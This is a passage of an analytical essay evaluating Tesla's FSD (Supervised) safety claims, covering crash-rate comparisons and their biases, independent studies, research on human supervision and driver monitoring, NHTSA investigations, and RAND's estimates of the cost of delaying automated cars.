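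Drivers' choices about when to use FSD (Supervised) could have a large effect on how safe it appears. Suppose that, on one class of road, a tenth of the manual miles are ten times as dangerous as the rest because of ice, glare or heavy traffic. The average manual mile would then be 1.9 times as dangerous as an easy one. If drivers used the system only on easy miles, it would appear 1.9 times as safe as manual driving even if it had no effect on safety.

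This example is deliberately extreme, since some people do use the system in heavy traffic and rain, but the bias is real. Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers, so the person has to drive some of the riskiest miles.

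According to Tesla's own data, people driving Teslas manually on highways had 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. Tesla reports the same reduction for FSD (Supervised) on North American highways. Differences in roads, traffic and driving habits can evidently affect collision rates as much as Tesla says its software does.

The cars differ too, since Tesla only began fitting HW4 in 2023 and the manual group includes much older cars with active safety features. Owners who pay for FSD (Supervised) may also differ from other owners in age, income or caution. Koopman suspects that those who pay are more mature and live in wealthier areas with better roads. Tesla could test this by checking whether FSD subscribers also crash less when they drive manually.

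### Taking over before a crash

A supervised system's safety record can reasonably get credit when the driver prevents a crash by taking over. It is harder to decide how to count a crash that happens even though the driver took over.

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD (Supervised) if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires makers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the system was last on. Tesla argues that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that people can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger. If a car drifts into the wrong lane, for example, and the driver spends eight seconds trying to recover before a collision, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

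The five-second rule probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Eliminating the advantage would require about 370 more major collisions between five and 30 seconds, nearly as many as Tesla counted within the first five. Some crashes in the longer window would also have nothing to do with the software, such as when a driver takes over to park and hits a post.

Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report was useless for judging safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous. The later figures by road class are better than those he criticised. For FSD (Supervised) to be more dangerous than manual driving, differences in conditions, cars, drivers and crash counting would have to account for more than the whole of its apparent twofold advantage. That seems unlikely for airbag crashes, though a benefit much smaller than twofold is quite possible.

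This conclusion doesn't apply to the 2016 version of Autopilot, which was much less capable, or to deaths, which Tesla doesn't report separately.

### Near misses and the first European customers

Tesla also cites data on automatic emergency braking, which is much more common than crashes. In North America, cars using FSD (Supervised) triggered it 73% to 84% less often than manually driven Teslas. Tesla reasons that a crash was likely each time the braking activated.

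Emergency braking may be a poor proxy for collisions. Local access roads had the largest reduction in emergency braking, 84%, but the smallest reduction in major collisions, 40%. One explanation is that FSD (Supervised) often brakes before the emergency system would, which would account for part of the drop in emergency braking.

Between 10 April and 24 August 2026, about 70,000 customers in five European countries drove 102 million kilometres with FSD Supervised on and had 12 collisions. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's headline result as a 4.1-fold advantage over manual driving with active safety features, and notes that Reuters independently verified the counts.

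| Roads in the five countries | FSD (Supervised) | Manual driving with active safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 3 collisions in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km |

Accounting for road mix also changes this comparison. At the manual rates, the same highway and non-highway distances would have produced about 40 collisions instead of 12, so the advantage is closer to 3.4-fold. Because 12 collisions is a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 6.5-fold by chance. In July, after 65 million kilometres, Tesla had reported a 5.2-fold advantage.

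The European result is therefore consistent with the twofold American one, and it has the same problem, because drivers chose when to use the system. The European drivers were also in their first months with the system and faced stricter attention rules than American drivers.

### Independent studies of other makes

Researchers outside the companies rarely know whether a system was on when a car crashed, so they usually compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. This avoids the bias from drivers turning the system on mainly for easy miles, because it counts all of a car's crashes, or all of those on a certain type of road.

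In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, analysed insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She looked at rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, which partial automation should prevent, on the limited-access roads where makers intend it to be used. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

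| Cars and data | Effect of crash avoidance features | What partial automation added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nissan Rogue, claims for damage to others (HLDI) | 8% fewer | No further reduction |
| BMW and Mini, claims for damage to others (HLDI) | 13% fewer, or 25% with adaptive cruise control | No significant further reduction |
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes (Cicchino) | 49% fewer, or 54% with adaptive cruise control | 62% fewer in total |
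| BMW, lane departures (Cicchino) | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Nissan's partial automation probably didn't cause the apparent safety benefit. The reduction in rear-end crashes went from 54% to 62%, which removes about a sixth of the remaining crashes, and Rogues with partial automation and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than cars without such equipment. But the apparent benefit was just as large when Cicchino repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use the system on those roads, and its lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle.

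She found that headlights were a likely explanation, because the differences were greatest in the dark and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. BMW's 25% figure has a similar weakness as evidence for adaptive cruise control, because cars with that feature also had a more capable emergency braking system.

Cicchino cites a separate study by Leslie and colleagues that compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free highway system. It reported no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end or lane departure crashes on limited-access highways. GM claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, but Koopman notes that this is not a count of all crashes. At Tesla's highway rate, there would be about 80 major collisions over that distance, regardless of fault.

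From this evidence, IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" in IIHS (2024). The studies don't quite prove that it is only a convenience. If owners used a system for 30% of their freeway driving and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in that portion, the car's freeway crash rate would fall by only about 6%, which these studies could easily miss. The cars studied are also from 2013 to 2019, and IIHS accepts that newer systems may work better. Nobody has done a comparable study of FSD (Supervised). But for the kind of partial automation that most carmakers sold in the first few years that Musk was making the argument, the best independent evidence shows no clear safety benefit beyond that of emergency braking.

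### What federal crash reports can show

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of crashes involving partial automation under NHTSA's 2021 reporting order, about 85% of the total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026).

This share doesn't show whether Tesla's system is better or worse than the others unless we also know how many miles each was driven. If Tesla customers drove 90% of all miles with partial automation, they would have about a third fewer reported crashes per mile than everyone else. If they drove 50%, they would have nearly six times as many. Lambert accepts that Tesla's larger mileage may explain its larger number of crashes. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, while a maker without such equipment may never learn of a crash.

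Tesla redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no descriptions. Lambert has been identifying fatal Tesla crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, with local news. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases identified this way, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

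*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the monthly total reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes. This allows a rough repeat of Musk's 2016 comparison. If customers kept up the spring's pace of 29 million miles a day, they drove about 900 million miles with FSD (Supervised) that month, which works out to one fatal crash per 225 million miles. Adding Autopilot's unknown mileage would increase the distance per fatal crash.

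That looks better than the national average, but with only four crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 88 million miles to one per 800 million. The cars and roads being compared also still differ.

Trends are a little more informative. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. Highway crashes had risen by 160% in a year, and crashes on other roads by 186%. The newsletter argues that crashes are growing faster than mileage, and notes that the non-highway share of FSD driving rose from 36% to 42%. By Tesla's own rates, that shift would make crashes only about 7% more frequent, which can't explain much of the increase. Growth in total mileage probably explains most of it, but the federal reports don't include the mileage needed to check.

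The 950 crashes also provide a rough check on the five-second rule. Customers drove about 7 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in those nine months, mostly in North America, so there was roughly one federally reported airbag crash per 7 million miles. That is fewer crashes than Tesla's own rate implies, even though the federal count uses a 30-second window and includes Autopilot. The reports therefore give no sign that the shorter window leaves out many crashes, but they may be incomplete, and NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla reports crashes.

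In June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require data on mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims. NHTSA describes the crash reports as an early warning of defects, and they do serve that purpose, since a cluster of crashes at railway crossings can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the total mileage. NHTSA is investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and such a fault could justify a recall whatever the average crash rate.

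### A study that could settle the question

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Tesla could take a large group of owners who don't have FSD (Supervised) and offer it free to half of them, chosen by lottery. Researchers would compare all the crashes in each half, whether or not the system was on. The comparison then wouldn't be skewed by which miles drivers chose to use the system for, or by how many seconds before a crash they took over. The two halves would also have about the same mix of cars and people.

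The effect would be diluted because many owners would use the offer only sometimes. Suppose it reduced major collisions by 10% across all their driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 1,400 major collisions in each half, or about 3 billion miles per half at the current rate for manual driving. If each half had 500,000 cars driving 1,000 miles a month, that would take about six months. Minor collisions are three times as common as major ones, so including them would shorten the trial to less than two months.

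Tesla has enough cars for a trial of this size and already sends them software remotely. Outside researchers would need access to the mileage and crash records, and to insurance and police data for crashes severe enough to destroy a car's transmitter.

If Tesla won't run a trial, researchers could compare owners' total crash rates before and after they subscribe, using similar owners who never subscribe as a control. This would be less convincing than a trial, because people may subscribe when their commute changes or they buy a new car, but it would still be better than comparing miles driven with the system on and off.

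Even in the trial, a change in the death rate would be hard to detect. At the national rate, each half would have about 35 deaths over 3 billion miles, enough to detect a halving but not a 10% change.

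## Human supervision and the condition "when used correctly"

The condition "when used correctly" in Musk's safety claim requires the driver to watch the road and take over before the software's mistakes cause crashes. Tesla's crash figures include its customers' lapses, so they reflect how people supervise the software in practice. They don't show how often drivers fail to supervise it, or how drivers' attention will change as the software improves. Psychologists were studying how people supervise machines decades before cars could steer themselves.

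### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this job is close to impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators who only watch also lose the manual skills they would need in an emergency.

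Operators of automated plants also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Buyers of partial automation need only an ordinary driving licence, although Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice.

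The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, because a road gives people more to look at than a control panel. But McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain in *Underload on the Road* that a driver on a monotonous motorway can have so little to do that attention fades. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) measured this in 48 drivers in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*. After 40 minutes of monotonous automated driving, the drivers detected signals less accurately and reacted more slowly.

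Sleepiness adds to the problem. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports three randomised simulator studies with 59 people, who each spent about 48 minutes driving and another 48 supervising a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. Supervising brought out tiredness that driving had hidden.

The best contrary evidence comes from real motorways. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, had 71 people with no experience of partial automation drive a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo, with the automation on and off. They found no significant difference in heart rate, in a heartbeat measure of mental effort, or in how fast drivers responded to a vibration on the arm. Their statistical analysis gave strong evidence that there was no difference.

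This is a careful study, but its conditions made it easy to stay alert. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, the vibration came every 3 to 5 seconds, and a researcher sat in the passenger seat. Lohani and colleagues warn that experienced users may respond differently. The experiments suggest that people can supervise an unfamiliar car well for a short time.

### Trust, and confusion about what the car is doing

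Around 2012, in one of the first trials with ordinary users, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them. According to Google's progress report for October 2015, one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone from. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, described others napping and putting on make-up. Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and gave up partial automation to develop cars that need no driver. It published anecdotes rather than counts, so we can't tell from the trial how common such behaviour was.

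Later studies measured driver disengagement. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second Volvo study, which followed 29 volunteers for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation on than off. Of three groups with different software versions, the one with the newest was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. These studies measured attention rather than crashes. A glance at a phone is probably less dangerous when the car is steering itself,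 so more distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

A driver can also look at a danger and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been explicitly told about the system's limits. Still, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

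Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, and requiring hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Some may have worried less about hitting a bag than about hitting a car. But the result is hard to dismiss, because these drivers were using the system correctly by any measure a carmaker can take. They expected the car to deal with the object and realised too late that it wouldn't.

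*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. The users found the hands-on-wheel check easy to get round, and some knowingly broke the conditions of use. Others used the systems in unsafe places because they didn't know the systems' limits.

Drivers may also be wrong about whether the automation is on. Ford's BlueCruise keeps steering when the driver adjusts the wheel within the lane, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop centring the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. A driver used to BlueCruise could nudge the wheel in a car with one of the other systems and wrongly assume the car is still steering. Volvo's system has switched itself off without an alert when the driver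 unbuckled.

Even when drivers know the system is on, they may not know who has control. In a simulator study of 24 drivers, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) programmed a car to steer without warning towards a motorcyclist during overtaking. Drivers had to correct the steering, and they felt less in control when the wheel resisted them. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because the sample was small and young and the simulated systems were deliberately simple.

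### The time it takes to regain control

Most research on how drivers take back control concerns conditional automation, in which the car warns the driver first. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers. In one large set of experiments it cites, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after a warning to make their first deliberate input. A car at 110 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. Averages for individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a warning timed for the average driver will be too late for some.

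Partial automation may fail without warning, so the driver has to notice the mistake before correcting it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites experiments on such silent failures in which drivers braked later than in manual driving. Drivers who were doing something else when the lane-keeping failed responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

A supervising driver can have very little time to correct a mistake. Suppose that a car at 50 km/h normally brakes gently for a red light, at 3 m/s², so it has to start braking 32 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in 12 metres by braking hard, at 8 m/s². That leaves the driver 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, to realise that the car isn't going to stop and get a foot on the brake. Professional test drivers deal with this by taking over early, before they know whether the car will make a mistake.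 An owner who did the same at every light would get little benefit from the system.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers the largest recent collection of real takeovers, with 16,446 by 364 drivers in 99 car models. In about two-thirds of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they had begun to act before the automation switched off, so many were clearly paying attention.

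Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if both kept their speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average. Some of this is unavoidable, since people take over because a gap is closing and brakes need time to work. The results show that switching to manual control doesn't end the danger at once, but without similar situations in manual driving for comparison, they don't show that automation made these situations worse.

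### When better software leads to more crashes

Given these findings, better software might make supervised driving more dangerous. Let e be the number of dangerous errors the software makes per mile and m the share that the driver misses. The rate of crashes from such errors is e × m.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will see one a month, which is a good reason to stay alert. If the driver misses 1 error in 1,000, there will be one crash per million miles. If the software then improves tenfold, the driver will see an error only about once every ten months. If the driver relaxes as a result and misses 1 error in 50, there will be one crash per 500,000 miles, twice the rate before the software improved.

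| Dangerous error every | Share the driver misses | Crash every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 500,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles, with better driver monitoring | 1 in 200 | 2 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 500,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | All of them | 1 million miles |
| 10 million miles | All of them | 10 million miles |

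Better software reduces crashes if it cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors that drivers miss. In the example, errors became 10 times rarer, but drivers became 20 times more likely to miss one. With a driver who misses 1 in 50, errors would have to become 20 times rarer to match the original crash rate.

Drivers can't miss more than 100% of the software's mistakes, so sufficiently good software is safe even if nobody is watching. The danger comes when the software is good enough that people stop watching but still needs their supervision. Carmakers can reduce this danger by keeping drivers attentive or by moving quickly from supervised to driverless operation.

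The model leaves out the benefits of automation, such as preventing crashes that tired or distracted drivers would have caused. Supervised driving could therefore become more dangerous than it was last year and still be safer than manual driving, which is what Musk's premise compares it with.

Nobody outside Tesla can determine e and m separately for FSD (Supervised), because crash rates measure only their product. Tesla reports that the rate of major collisions with FSD (Supervised) fell from one year to the next on non-highway roads. If so, the software has improved faster on those roads than drivers have relaxed, although changes in who uses the system and where could also have contributed. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, but it is weak evidence of how drivers will behave once errors are ten times rarer.

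### How cars check on their drivers

The oldest driver monitoring uses a sensor that detects whether the driver is applying a turning force to the steering wheel. It can't distinguish a resting hand from no hand, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. Cameras that track the head or eyes are better at detecting where the driver is looking. When either type of sensor detects a problem, the car warns the driver in stages. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 first showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light, then a red icon with one tone and then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

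IIHS set standards for such safeguards in 2024 (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). When a driver disengages, the car should give both a visual alert and a sound or vibration within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind of alert or start an emergency procedure within 20 seconds, and begin to slow down within 35. At 65 mph, a car that meets the standard can therefore travel about a kilometre with nobody watching before it begins to slow down.

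Of the first 14 systems, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table gives IIHS ratings for some of them.

| System and model tested | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexus Teammate (LS) | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise (GMC Sierra) | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise (Mustang Mach-E) | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
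| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Mercedes-Benz steering assist (C-Class) | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 (G90) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The testers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face and, for hands-free systems, had the driver hold a block of foam the size of a phone. BMW's system didn't react to a covered lens, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera. Ford's system detected the covered lens at once but not the foam block. Some of the overall ratings also reflect other features, and Ford's was lower because of how its system worked with seat belts and emergency braking. The ratings measure design rather than crashes, and the Tesla software tested predated a recall in December 2023.

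Warnings change what drivers do, though not always in the intended way. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024) gave 14 people a 2020 Model 3 for a month, after 90 minutes of training. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect it.

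From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of more serious warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and when to nudge the wheel. As the month went on, they looked away and did other things more, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning. Lockouts, the last resort, were rare. There were 16 in all, 12 of them for one driver.

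A small sample of mostly men can't represent all Tesla owners, and the cars at the time monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. But the drivers adapted closely to what the car measured. If a car requires an occasional tug on the wheel, people will learn to tug it. A camera that checks their eyes should therefore have more effect on where they look.

Letting drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off may also help keep their hands on the wheel. In a survey of 1,260 owners described in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, users of such systems were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off in demanding situations. The results are self-reported, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways.

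### The Autopilot recall and the FSD investigations

The first known Autopilot death had already raised the question of correct use. Federal investigators later found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used the system. NHTSA nevertheless closed its first investigation in January 2017 without a recall.

NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. Investigators examined 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, a kind of crash that can result from confusion about which mode is active. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which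 foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers with a system they could use almost anywhere.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States. Its remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer outside its intended conditions, and suspension of Autosteer for repeated misuse. Owners didn't have to visit a workshop, and Tesla could change the checks on almost every car within weeks.

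NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately began another into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. The crashes alone wouldn't prove that the remedy had failed, because even a good one wouldn't prevent them all. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional and let drivers reverse it, which is harder to defend because the safeguard was meant to protect against their own inattention.

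According to Electrek, three federal inquiries into FSD were under way in March 2026. The first concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million cars. Sun glare or particles in the air had affected the cameras, but the system either didn't detect the problem or didn't alert the driver until just before the crash. NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis, which is usually the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall.

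Tesla began work on a better detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, so that the operator knows when to act. In these crashes, the drivers had to recognise for themselves that the car could no longer detect its surroundings properly, in conditions that may have impaired their own view too.

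Another inquiry, into traffic violations, began in October 2025 with 58 reports involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Six reports described cars that entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. In each case, the software made the error and the driver failed to correct it in time. The third inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes, affects what anyone can learn about the other two.

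### Tesla's looser checks and its evidence on attention

Tesla has since relaxed some of its requirements. In 2024 it began letting American drivers use FSD (Supervised) without regularly touching the wheel, as long as the cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. In December 2025 Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in almost every American state.

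Relying on the camera instead of the steering wheel is reasonable, since drivers learn to satisfy a steering sensor without paying attention and the test-track drivers did no better with their hands on the wheel. Letting drivers text, however, removes the supervision that the whole safety claim depends on. Musk argues that strict monitoring leads people to switch the system off, text while steering by hand, and switch it on again. That is certainly worse than texting with the system on. Whether allowing texting reduces harm depends on how many people already switch the system off to text and how many more would start texting, and Tesla has published neither number.

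Tesla's own figures suggest that its drivers are attentive. In its European dossier, Tesla reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company takes this as a sign that monitoring works even without prompts to hold the wheel. Few lane changes followed a warning, and only 0.6% came within 7 seconds after a request to look back at the road.

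The fatigue result is large and opposite to what the simulator studies found. Constant monitoring could explain it, because a driver who is warned for looking away may stay more alert than one who gets no warnings. But fatigue depends heavily on the time of day, which Tesla couldn't control for, so owners who mostly use the system on daytime trips will appear less tired whatever its effect. The lane-change figure has a different weakness, because it counts only the inattention that Tesla's monitoring detected. Independent researchers could settle much of this by filming a sample of experienced owners for several months and judging their attention from the video.

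### The comparison with aircraft autopilots

Musk's comparison with the autopilot in aircraft, "after which our system is named", supports the claim that some accidents with an automatic system are no reason to ban it if it prevents more. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary drivers can supervise a car safely.

Airline pilots train for the type of aircraft they fly and regularly practise handling failures in a simulator. Bainbridge considered frequent practice on a realistic simulator essential where operators must react quickly. Tesla's customers can begin using FSD (Supervised) on public roads without any practice in taking over, and they may have to correct failures they have never seen.

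Pilots also have more time. An airliner at cruising height usually has minutes before a fault becomes irrecoverable, and controllers keep it miles from other aircraft or a thousand feet above or below them. A car passes within a metre or two of oncoming traffic, and its driver may have a second or two to respond. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. She wrote that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

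An airliner has two pilots, who can check each other and divide the work. Its autopilot also has a simpler task than a car's automated driving system, because it mostly holds the height, speed and course the crew has chosen and doesn't have to predict whether a child will step off the kerb.

Even with these advantages, handovers sometimes go wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and didn't recover in the about four minutes before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Airlines kept using autopilots but gave pilots more training in manual flying and stall recovery.

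Driving on a quiet motorway comes closest to flying with an autopilot, because all traffic moves in one direction and there are few surprises. Tesla has extended supervised driving to city streets, where the driver has the least time to respond to errors.

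## The moral argument from the cost of delay

If supervised driving saves lives, every month of waiting costs some. In 2016 Musk concluded that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" of Autopilot out of fear of bad press or legal liability. He made the argument in one sentence, but it needs three premises:

1. Releasing the product lowers the expected number of deaths.
2. Nothing else available now would lower it as much.
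3. A company's reputation and legal costs do not outweigh those lives.

Therefore the company should release the product now.

Few people would reject the third premise as stated, although bad press can also cause deaths if it turns people against a technology that works. The first two premises are factual claims and are much easier to dispute.

### How many lives are directly at stake

American drivers averaged one death per 89 million miles, or about 1.5 deaths over the distance that customers had driven on Autopilot by June 2016. Even if Autopilot had halved the risk, it would have saved less than one life by then. A short delay would therefore have directly caused few deaths, and the argument for urgency depended on the lives the system might save later, in more cars.

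Customers now drive about 29 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised). At the same rate, that would mean roughly 120 deaths a year. If the system halved that number, it would save 60 lives a year, and if it made driving 50% more dangerous, it would cause 60 more deaths. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because Teslas are newer than the average car.

The first premise concerns expected deaths, so it can be true of a product that might be harmful. Suppose, with invented odds, that a supervised system has a 70% chance of cutting deaths by 20% and a 30% chance of raising them by 30%. On average, releasing it would cut deaths by 5%, or 6 a year out of 120. If the company could find out which was true and withdraw a harmful system, the expected cut would be 14%, or about 17 deaths a year. Finding out would therefore save about 11 more lives a year, nearly twice the 6 expected from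 releasing the system without knowing.

The argument also implies that Tesla has a greater obligation than Musk acknowledged. If it is wrong to withhold a lifesaving product, it is hard to see why a company may charge a price that most owners won't pay. Tesla could reasonably reply that the revenue pays for further development, but it would then be accepting that a company may leave some people without the product for the sake of a later benefit.

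### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The most thorough attempt to calculate the harm caused by delay concerns highly automated cars, which drive without a human supervisor. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argued that waiting for perfect cars leaves far-from-perfect humans at the wheel, and that perfection might be unattainable or too expensive. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves quantified this argument. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

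*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. Users choose how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve. They also choose how much people would drive without automated cars, how much more they would drive with them, whether ordinary cars become safer, and whether improvements reach cars already sold. Kalra and Groves explain that the model doesn't predict any of these things.

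Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing two policies: allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they are much safer. Over about 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios. Over about 30 years, waiting never produced fewer deaths, and in many scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

In one example, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

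RAND had the study peer reviewed. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle developer, and said he had no influence on the work. Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, quoted a representative of state highway safety offices who called the analysis "deeply speculative" and an injury researcher who thought its statistical arguments "make good sense". Both descriptions are fair, because the arithmetic is sound but the inputs are guesses about the next half-century.

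### What drives the result

If we ignore changes in how much people drive, the number of lives saved in a year is

D × a × s

where D is the number of deaths there would be without automated cars, a is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and s is how much safer they are than humans. Suppose that D is 53,000 throughout, and that adoption and safety rise in straight lines. The formula then gives 1.11 million and 570,000 lives for RAND's two futures, close to the published totals. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

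| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
| --- | --- |
| On sale in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% safer by 2035 | 1.11 million |
| On sale in 2040 at 90% safer | 570,000 |
| On sale in 2040 at 90% safer, but adopted twice as fast | 860,000 |
| On sale in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 130,000 |
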